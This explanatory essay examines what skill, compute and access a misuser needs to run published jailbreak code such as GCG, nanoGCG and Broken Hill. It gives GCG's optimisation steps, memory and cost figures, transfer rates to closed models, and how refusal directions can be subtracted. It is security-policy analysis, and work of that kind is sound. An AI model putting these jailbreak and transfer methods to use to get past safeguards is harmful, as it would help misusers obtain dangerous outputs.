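# What it takes to use published jailbreak code: skill, computing power and access

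## What published attack code is and what can stand in a user's way

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model comply with a request that its safeguards should refuse. Chatbot users have long written jailbreaks by hand, and researchers also write programs that search for them automatically. Researchers often publish the code with the paper so other researchers can check the results and developers can test their own models, but anyone else can download it too. How much the code helps a malicious person with little skill depends on what it needs to run and on what that person could have done without it.

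### Refusals, classifiers and attacks on them

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, some of it dangerous. Its developers then train it further on examples and ratings that favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. This teaches the model a tendency to refuse but usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and an oddly worded request can still get the model to reveal it.

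For this reason some providers put a second system around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably innocent. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users but makes it harder for attackers to get harmful requests through. The company also restricts who gets access and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse.

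Trained refusals and classifiers can fail separately. When a researcher posted in June 2026 about getting Fable 5 past its refusals, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because the classifiers run apart from the model and were still working. The technical point is sound, though the company had an obvious interest in that reading. An attack can work very well against a model without a classifier and fail against a service that screens the same model's answers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, often have no classifier, since whoever runs the model decides whether to add one. The provider makes that decision for a closed service, which users reach only through the provider's app or programming interface (API).

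A jailbreak copied from a forum is finished text. The user pastes it in, adds a request and sees whether it works. A search program produces such texts. The user gives it a harmful request and a target model, meaning the model under attack. The program then writes a candidate input, tries it, scores the result and revises, sometimes thousands of times. Running the program takes more than a web browser, but it may find a new jailbreak after the provider has blocked the old one. A skilled person can also run it once and post the jailbreak it found, which others can then use without running the program themselves.

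### How researchers describe and score an attack

Suppose a drinks company trains a chatbot to refuse all help with making lemonade, and somebody sets a program to work on it.

With white-box access, the program has the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the chance of a recipe. With grey-box access, it gets part of the internals, most often token probabilities, the likelihoods that the model assigns to each possible next word or word piece. If the chance that the reply opens with "Sure" rises from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the search is making progress, even though the chatbot still refuses. With black-box access, the program gets only the reply, and a flat refusal gives it much less information about what to try next. Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box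 access to any open-weight model. Closed services mostly offer black-box access, and some add a limited view of token probabilities.

Suppose the researchers try 100 different lemonade requests and get answers to 60. The attack success rate (ASR) is 60%, but it depends on what a judge, either a person or another model, counts as an answer. A lenient judge may count replies that agree to help but give the wrong ingredients. If a stricter judge rejects those replies, the ASR might drop to 35% with no change in the attack or the chatbot. Success rates are therefore hard to compare when they come from different judges, or from programs that had different numbers of tries at each request.

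An attack transfers if it was developed on one model and also works on another. Someone might search for an attack on a free open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and then paste the result into a company's closed chatbot. Transfer could therefore let them benefit from a white-box search without white-box access to the chatbot.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most requests in a harm domain, here the whole subject of lemonade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe universal jailbreaks as ones that consistently break safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries; Anthropic describes a method that very broadly bypasses them. Neither description gives a number, and each study sets its own threshold. A universal jailbreak appeals to misusers because it can be reused once someone has found it, whereas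 a narrow one may fail on the next question.

### Seven barriers

A person who has downloaded an attack program can get stuck at any of these points:

- Access to the model. A program that needs gradients cannot run directly against a service that returns only text.
- Computing power. White-box attacks run the target model on the user's own or rented graphics processors (GPUs), which need enough memory to hold it.
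- Number of queries. Each attempt on the target is a target call. Many programs also make attacker calls, to a helper model that writes or revises the prompts.
- Money, for GPU time and for API fees.
- Working software. Research code depends on particular versions of other packages, and its authors may have stopped maintaining it.
- Skill, both to set the program up and to notice when its output is worthless.
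- Keeping an account open. Providers can suspend customers whose requests look like an attack.

The barriers are linked, so a low figure for one, such as a few dollars in fees, is little guide to the difficulty of an attack until the others are known. Money can buy computing power and sometimes skilled help. It does less to protect the user's account, because a search that sends thousands of suspicious requests gives the provider thousands of chances to notice. Searching on a private copy of an open-weight model puts no account at risk, but it requires the hardware to run the model. If the real target is a closed service, the user must also rely on the attack transferring to it.

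### Skill with models and expertise in the harmful field

"Skill" covers two abilities, and a person may have one without the other. One is knowing how to get a language model to do things. The other is knowing the subject, such as chemistry or network intrusion, well enough to use the answer.

Anthropic keeps them apart in its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft from the start of July 2026 that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

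| Axis | What assessors score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at the level of a cyber expert, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | One technique that covers many targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and language-model skill needed to go from known technique to working attack | Little prompting skill, few retries |
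| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower.

Publishing an attack program maximizes its discoverability. The effect on ease of weaponization is less clear, because that axis applies only once the attacker has the recipe. In its earlier outline of the scale, Anthropic gave low scores to jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries. A search program may need a great many retries, but it runs them automatically, so the human effort shifts from prompting to installing, configuring and repairing software. That shift makes the attack easier for a programmer, but it may make it harder for an unsophisticated misuser, someone who can follow instructions and pay small sums but cannot write or repair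 machine-learning code.

Capability gain depends on the other kind of skill, the expertise to judge outputs. Anthropic lowers the score when only some of a technique's many outputs are effective, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick the good ones. A novice can get past every safeguard and still be unable to tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one, and an attack success rate (ASR) does not measure that ability.

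The scale is a limited guide to how much jailbreaks help novices. It covers only cyberattacks, and it gives its highest marks for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, so those that mainly help beginners score lower. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale as a start on common standards, but point out that developers have a reason to rate their own products leniently. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a newer rating system in November 2026, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities.

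### The test for marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is how much a release adds to what a misuser could already do. The idea appears in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They named two factors on the attackers' side. Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from each other. Absorption and application capacity is their ability to understand and use what they read.

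Together these produce what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", the range of capability in which a release has the most impact. People below it cannot apply the knowledge, and people above it would have found it themselves. The zone's position depends on what the researchers release. Code helps less capable people most, since a strong programmer can rebuild it from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "script kiddie" case, named after the hackers' term for people who run tools they do not understand. With the right exploit code, some software flaws take almost no expertise to exploit, so the zone extends down to beginners.

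Releasing jailbreak code helps a misuser most when they could not carry out the attack without it but can with it. It helps little if the attack is still too hard with the code, because the person has no suitable GPU, cannot fix a broken installation or loses the account halfway through. It also helps little if a jailbreak is easy to get without the code. Establishing the first case requires evidence that people fail even with the code, while the second requires evidence that they succeed without it. In the first case, better packaging or cheaper computing could make the attack feasible next year. In the second, withholding the code protects nobody because people can already do the same harm without it.

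*Security Stress Test* (2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for anyone with API access. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, so a new search program would have given someone attacking that model almost no extra help.

A jailbroken answer is useful only to the extent that it improves on other sources. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result caught policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have done as well, and follow-up studies that measured the uplift had less clear-cut results. Goldstein and Sastry also consider cost, reliability and ease of use, since a criminal is unlikely to choose an expensive,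 unreliable system whose malware is no better than existing malware. They distinguish what a system can plausibly do from what people do with it in practice, and known misusers mostly rely on simpler methods than research code.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when in the example no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could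 produce the same demonstration. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a few days earlier CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

An estimate of the uplift from published attack code should state whether its baseline is a world without that one program or a world without any program like it. This choice matters especially for published code because twenty programs together may add a good deal even if the twentieth adds almost nothing to the other nineteen. Researchers often argue that a release makes little difference because similar work is already public or soon will be. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision, and would have researchers ask what policy they want the whole field to follow.

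### Release or restraint

Whether publishing an attack improves security depends on how much it helps defenders as well as attackers. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the problem, if a remedy exists, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it. Ordinary software flaws tend to meet these conditions, since a patch often takes weeks to produce and then spreads automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research does, and tentatively concluded that publishing it would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. But their main examples were attacks that exploit social habits, such as faking a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A jailbreak of a closed service is closer to a software flaw, because one company controls the system and can change it for every user at once. A jailbreak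 of an open-weight model is worse for defenders because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

The case for release rests on how well that repair process can work. Within about two weeks of reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, without users having to install anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class from a few examples. A published program can supply many such examples, and outsiders can use it to check whether the next model is harder to break. Private reporting is a poor substitute when the company doesn't respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a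 chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Keeping attack code secret would also do little against capable attackers, who can develop their own methods, and would withhold it from the many defenders who lack a large laboratory's resources.

The first argument for withholding attack code is that it disproportionately helps people who could not have built the attack themselves, since experts can work from the paper. Defences, meanwhile, may be late, partial or absent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and its fix after the Amazon report made the classifier flag more harmless coding requests. DeepSeek's new model was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that had been public since the previous one. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more disclosure, consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before a fix, because others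 could use it to obtain dangerous information in the meantime. Researchers can also publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe set out a range from basic results through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and a team could describe its findings publicly while giving the working program only to developers. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often prompts other people to write the missing tools.

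## A gradient-based attack and its public code: GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and published its code with the paper. GCG is still the standard example of a white-box attack. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string that often looks like gibberish. Earlier attempts to automate jailbreaking had worked poorly, partly because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

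### The objective

To attack the drinks company's chatbot that refuses to help with lemonade, GCG searches for a suffix that makes the chatbot likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to make lemonade". A model that has started an answer this way tends to continue it. GCG does not target a particular recipe, because many recipes would do and the attacker may not know any of them. The target opening repeats the request because a suffix chosen only to produce "Sure" might make the chatbot agree to something other than helping with lemonade.

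Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The program tries to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

and may change only the suffix tokens. The probability on the right is the product of the probabilities of each token in the opening, given everything before it. If a better suffix raises it from one in a million to one in ten, the loss falls from 13.8 to 2.3.

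A low loss does not guarantee that the model will answer the request. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran a related attack on Google's Gemma-7B in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, and the model often produced the desired opening and then immediately refused. Someone still has to read the output or pay for a judge model to check it.

### Why the search needs gradients

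The suffix in the main 2023 experiments has 20 tokens. According to Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account for general readers, models like Llama have about 32,000 tokens to choose from. That makes 640,000 ways to change a single token of the suffix, far too many to test at every step. GCG uses gradients to draw up a shortlist:

1. The program calculates how the loss would respond if it could shift each position slightly towards each token in the vocabulary. No such in-between tokens exist, so the results are only estimates. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 possible changes.
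2. It picks 512 of those changes at random and runs each altered input through the model to get its exact loss.
3. It adopts the change with the lowest loss and starts again, for 500 steps.

Only the first stage needs gradients. The program calculates them by working backwards from the loss through every layer of the model to the input, which requires the weights at each layer. A service that reports token probabilities could in principle support the second stage, but the program would then have to choose its 512 candidates at random from all 640,000.

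GCG improves on an earlier program, AutoPrompt, mainly through one small change. AutoPrompt decides in advance which position to change and tests candidates only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. Zou and colleagues used both programs, with the same number of tests per step, to search for one suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 36% of them and GCG's on 88%.

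The program finds such a shared suffix by adding up the losses for several requests, bringing in each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can add up losses from several models in the same way. GCG's shared suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84 of 100 requests not used in the search. When the team ran a separate search for each request, it succeeded on only 56 of 100. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model with much weaker safeguards, the shared suffix worked on 98% of requests and separate searches on 99%. These results and models date from 2023, and Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success.

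### Memory and running time

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB of memory before the attack starts. GCG needs less memory than training because it never changes the weights, but testing candidates also takes memory. For each candidate, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text. With 512 candidates of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, those scores take up about 3.3 GB at two bytes each. With the Llama 3 models' vocabulary of about 128,000, they take up roughly 13 GB. Testing the candidates in smaller batches saves memory but is usually slower.

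Searching on several models at once multiplies the computing power and memory needed. For one of their suffixes, Zou and colleagues used four models, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. The weights alone take up 80 GB at two bytes per parameter. The notes in the original code repository list the hardware as one or more NVIDIA A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied computing resources for many of the experiments.

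Testing 512 candidates in each of 500 steps means running the model 256,000 times for a single request. Finding a shared suffix for 25 requests could take up to 6.4 million runs per model at the same settings, though it takes fewer in practice because the program adds the requests gradually.

Boreiko and colleagues convert such counts into floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. They estimate two operations per parameter for every token processed, plus twice as many for the backward calculation that produces gradients. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens therefore takes about 1.4 trillion operations, and the full attack on one request takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. The gradients account for less than 1% of that, because the program calculates them once per step and then tests 512 candidates. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would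 need about an hour. A longer prompt would increase that time, while an early success or the reuse of earlier calculations would reduce it.

Counting operations makes attacks comparable across different hardware. The count also covers every model an attack uses, including helpers and judges, which a count of queries to the target would leave out. Boreiko and colleagues used this measure to compare two text filters that defended Llama-2-7B against random search, an attack that changes suffix tokens without using gradients. On 50 requests, each filter cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 62%. But the median attack took about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations against one filter and more than four times as many against the other. The researchers regard the second filter as offering a false sense of security, since an attacker with more computing power gets through just as often.

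Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the measure, which is that a jailbreak copied from a website counts as zero operations. Random search also starts from a ready-made prompt and suffix, and its total leaves out the work that went into them. The researchers argue that this matters little because developers are likely to patch ready-made material in newer models. That is often true of closed services, but FAR.AI found an old DeepSeek jailbreak still working on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that it is a poor general rule. An operation count also leaves out whether the model fits in memory, how long the user spent getting the program to work and how many runs failed before one succeeded.

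### Success on later open-weight models

Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG on ten open-weight models, using 300 requests from the standard HarmBench benchmark and a separate search for each request. Every model also had a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, in this case to be safe. A Llama 2 model trained for the job judged the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 92% of 2,000 answers. They then repeated the test with a simple filter that blocks text containing very unusual pairs of tokens. The memory figures below are each model's nominal parameter count multiplied by two bytes.

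| Model | Memory for weights | GCG | GCG behind the filter | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 26 GB | 70% | 0% | 98% |
| Starling-7B | 14 GB | 61% | 0% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14 GB | 36% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26 GB | 28% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 14 GB | 14% | 0% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 GB | 32% | 3% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 GB | 9% | 2% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 10% | 1% | 97% |
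| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 GB | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 GB | 24% | 3% | 94% |

GCG's average across the ten is 28%, well below what the 2023 paper's results suggest. Part of the drop for Llama-2-7B, from 56% to 36%, may come from the different requests, judge and system prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models look much harder for GCG to attack than Llama 2. But random search beat GCG on every model in the table and did better on Llama 3 than on Llama-2-7B, so GCG's results don't show that Llama 3 is harder to jailbreak in general. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained Llama 3.1 to resist gibberish, which would weaken this style of attack but not others.

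Random search was more effective than GCG against these models, even though it needs token probabilities but no gradients, which are the most demanding part of GCG. The comparison is a little unfair to GCG because random search started from ready-made material, but a misuser can download that material too.

The filter stopped almost all attacks by GCG in its original form. It needs no GPU memory and lets through 99.9% of ordinary English text. However, it blocked 29% of the benchmark's requests when the researchers translated them into German, and 69% in Finnish. A version of GCG adapted to the filter recovered to an average success rate of 24%. The original program would therefore fail against a service with such a filter, and adapting it takes someone who can rewrite the search.

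All ten models are small, and the newest are from 2024. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far larger, so each of the 256,000 runs takes more computation, and the weights alone may need many GPUs. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 GB, which would fill the memory of 25 GPUs of the kind that Zou and colleagues used.

### Three generations of code

The original repository was written to reproduce a paper. According to its notes, the code supports only models based on Llama or Pythia, another open-weight family, and running it on models with different tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) will probably produce silent errors. The program must locate exactly where the request, the suffix and the reply begin and end in the token sequence, and each family of models marks these boundaries differently. If the code gets them wrong, it may optimise the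 wrong stretch of text for an hour and then print a useless string without an error message. An expert would check the boundaries, but a beginner would more likely conclude that the attack doesn't work.

A year later, Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by some of the same researchers, released a much simpler version called *nanoGCG* (2024). It installs as an ordinary Python package and runs on open-weight models in the format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The company said it was making the attack "more accessible than ever" and that a new model or request would need only a few lines of code. This removes most of the work of adapting the code by hand to each model family. The stated purpose was to let people build on the method or test the robustness of their own systems.

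nanoGCG handles several problems that a novice might never have diagnosed. The search works on tokens, but the user pastes text, which the model may split into different tokens from those the search chose. By default, nanoGCG discards candidates that change when converted to text and back. It also stores the calculations for the part of the input before the suffix, so that it need not repeat them for every candidate, and users whose computers have little memory can test candidates in smaller groups. The standard run has 250 steps, half as many as in the paper.

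An optional feature uses a small model to screen the candidates so that the large model tests fewer. Gray Swan measured a speed-up of at most 2.9 times in its own implementation, compared with 5.6 times in the paper that introduced the technique. A 2.9-times speed-up would cut an hour's search to about 20 minutes, but the user has to load a second model and choose one that suits the first.

*Broken Hill*, released by the security consultancy Bishop Fox in September 2024, is a version of GCG for professional security testers as well as researchers. It produces a set of messages to send to another copy of the same model. A tester whose client has built a product on a known open-weight model can run the search privately and try the results on the product. This is a realistic use, and the attack does not have to transfer between different models, provided that the tester has identified the model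 correctly.

Broken Hill's documentation is far more extensive than the original code's and gives a fair idea of what can still go wrong. According to its reference page, *all command line options*, handling the model's scores is the step that uses the most memory. An experimental option moves that step to the computer's main processor. Another option spreads the work over several GPUs, but Bishop Fox had not tested it and thought it unlikely to make room for larger models. In the tool's 959-line *Model notes*, the entry for the Chinese model GLM-4 still had "TBD" for whether the developer had trained the model to avoid dangerous topics and whether the tool could defeat that training.

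Even researchers have trouble with this kind of software. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolbox that reimplements twelve attacks because existing versions often contain bugs and are hard to compare. It also records the computing resources each attack uses and makes runs repeatable. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)*, a help page for the commercial testing tool Promptfoo, warns that the method needs significant computing resources and suits dedicated research better than routine testing. It adds that only about 2% of the generated suffixes affect GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model from OpenAI. The 2023 paper reports much higher figures for GPT-3.5, but those are the share of requests that selected suffixes unlocked. A first-time user should expect results closer to Promptfoo's, with many suffixes that do nothing.

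### The case for publishing GCG

Zou and colleagues argued for releasing their method and code because the techniques were simple to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team that wanted to misuse language models would have found them. They judged the additional harm to be small "for the time being" because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They expected the danger to grow as language models began to act on their own, and wanted developers and users to understand it before then. They had also shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and kept the full suffixes out of the paper.

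The argument from simplicity is strong but limited. GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which positions it considers, and a competent machine-learning team could have written it from a description. Release also helped defenders in at least one traceable way. Boreiko and colleagues used 95 suffixes from earlier GCG runs when they designed their filter, which reduced the original attack's success to almost nothing.

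The main objection is that the code matters most to people who could run a program but not write one, and the argument about a dedicated team does not cover them. The argument became weaker still after nanoGCG, whose main appeal was that it took so little effort. Warning the companies helped only partly, because they could block the suffixes in the paper but anyone with the code could generate more. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues described the supply of such attacks as virtually unlimited and doubted that providers could ever fully fix the problem.

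Their point about existing jailbreaks is better support for release, but it is a claim about 2023 and needs rechecking for each new generation of models. It has held up well for the small open-weight models in the table. Random search outperforms GCG without using gradients, and people who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals directly.

### With a laptop or a rented GPU

A typical laptop cannot hold a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter in its graphics memory. It may still be able to run a compressed version, which takes 3.5 GB at half a byte per parameter. But the popular programs for running compressed models generally don't calculate the gradients that GCG needs. On an ordinary processor that performs a trillion operations a second, the full search would take about 100 hours per request, if the computer had enough main memory.

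A smaller model such as Llama-3.2-1B would fit, since its weights need only about 2 GB, but GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to it. GCG succeeded more often on Gemma-2-2B (32%) and Llama-3.2-3B (24%), and a good gaming laptop could probably run either attack in small batches. However, these models are very weak, and their answers are unlikely to tell a misuser much that a web search would not.

Renting a GPU solves most of the hardware problem. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the hour-long search on a 7-billion-parameter model costs $2 per request. If GCG works on one request in ten, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, the average is about $20 per success, though the specific request the user cares about may never work. With nanoGCG, a patient beginner could probably copy the published example and get a result on a supported model, but would be stuck if the package clashed with other software,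 the GPU ran out of memory, or the output looked fine but did nothing.

That person could not use the rented GPU to run GCG directly on a closed service, because GCG needs the model's weights and the service keeps them private. A single GPU also could not hold one of the largest open-weight models. If a model does fit, the user can run it without any filter and has easier ways around its refusals than searching for gibberish. The remaining reason for a misuser to run GCG is the hope that a suffix found on the rented machine will also work on a stronger model that someone else controls.

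## Carrying an attack from open models to closed services

Someone without a closed service's weights can use a search program against it in two ways. They can search on an open-weight model and paste the resulting suffix into the service, hoping that it transfers. This may take only a few calls to the service, but the suffix often fails there. Or they can search on the service itself, guided by any numbers that its API returns along with the text. The search then gets feedback from the service itself for as long as the provider returns those numbers.

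### Transfer rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested four GCG suffixes on five closed models, with 388 harmful requests that they had not used to find the suffixes. They found two of the suffixes using a pair of Vicuna models, and a third using the same pair plus two models from Guanaco, another open family. The fourth was the other three joined end to end.

| Share of requests answered | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
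|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row shows the strongest results, but to match them a user would have to try up to four suffixes and read the replies. The PaLM 2 figures are also higher than a single answer per attempt would give, since the researchers generated eight answers each time and counted a success if any one of them complied.

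Zou and colleagues questioned how general these rates were. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and earlier work on image models had found that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. That fits the high rate on GPT-3.5 and the very low rate on Claude 2, but it doesn't explain why Claude 1, which had no such link, answered 48% of requests.

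A longer search could also make transfer worse. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, as the suffix became too specialised for the models used to find it. A user who is unable to test on the target cannot tell when to stop.

### Later tests

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, is still a common target in this research, and it makes new attacks look strong. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) improved GCG's loss and its method of choosing tokens, then searched for one shared suffix on Vicuna-7B. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. The rates for plain GCG were 30%, 0%, 4% and 0%. The judging was careful, with a text match to remove obvious refusals, GPT-4 Turbo to assess the rest and people to confirm the result. But the test was small. The percentages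 suggest about 50 requests, so 4% is probably two answers, and the search had already used 25 of the requests in the test set.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different search method. Suffixes found using Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 51.2% to Gemini Pro, but only 12.2% to GPT-4. Adding Llama 3, which has a different tokenizer, raised the GPT-4 figure to 22.0%. Using more varied source models therefore helps, but the user has to run all of them.

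*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of source models. It used a version of GCG that other researchers had designed for transfer, with 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and GPT-4o as judge.

| Source of the suffix | Success on the source itself | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
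| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 3 was by far the hardest of the three models to attack, but its suffixes transferred best on average. The Vicuna row is hard to reconcile with the result from Xu and colleagues, whose Vicuna suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two results differ by 80 points, so neither is a good basis for planning. The teams used different searches, requests, judges and sizes of Vicuna, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

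Promptfoo doesn't explain how it reached its 2% estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old, but we can use it to roughly estimate a novice's costs. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of working, a novice would need 35 of them for an even chance of at least one success. At the earlier estimate of one hour and $2 per search, those 35 suffixes would cost about $70.

A trained generator could remove most of that work. *SALSA* (2026) describes a model that learns from suffixes found on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and writes new ones without a fresh search. The generator had near-total success on GPT-3.5 Turbo and beat an earlier generator on GPT-4o. Someone still has to collect the suffixes and train the generator, but if they published the trained model, other users would not need gradients.

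### Transfer to recent models

Success rates on recent closed models range from almost zero to nearly half, depending largely on the kind of attack. The clearest test of plain GCG concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Unlike in a jailbreak, the agent's user is the victim, but the search is the same. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes found on the small open model Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes built to work across many tasks. These rates cover only cases in which the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B, so a user starting from scratch would succeed less often.

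Other kinds of optimised prompt transfer better. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B transferred at average rates of 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% to GPT-5.1 and 47.5% to Gemini 3 Pro. Here too, the prompts fitted most closely to the source model may have transferred worst.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports success rates for the strongest version of its attack of 46.7% on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5, where all the earlier methods in the comparison scored zero. In many of the failures, the attack transferred to the model, which started to write a harmful answer, but a separate detection layer in the service then replaced that answer with a refusal.

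Whole conversations seem to transfer better than gibberish suffixes. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 invented conversations that had scored highest against gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's large open-weight model, and replayed them word for word on GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, where they transferred "at high rates". However, gpt-oss-120B was also the judge, and OpenAI made two of the three targets as well as the source, so those models may be similar. Even so, the result suggests that failed suffixes don't prove closed services are safe from attacks developed elsewhere.

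### When a suffix transfers

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the answers and agreed with people on 98.65% of a sample.

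Ball and colleagues use a "refusal direction" to explain why some suffixes transfer. Researchers find this direction by recording a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, averaging each set and taking the difference. Adding that difference to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues found that a suffix transfers more often if it pushes the activity strongly away from refusal, and that some requests are easier to jailbreak because they trigger refusal only weakly even without a suffix. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied by model.

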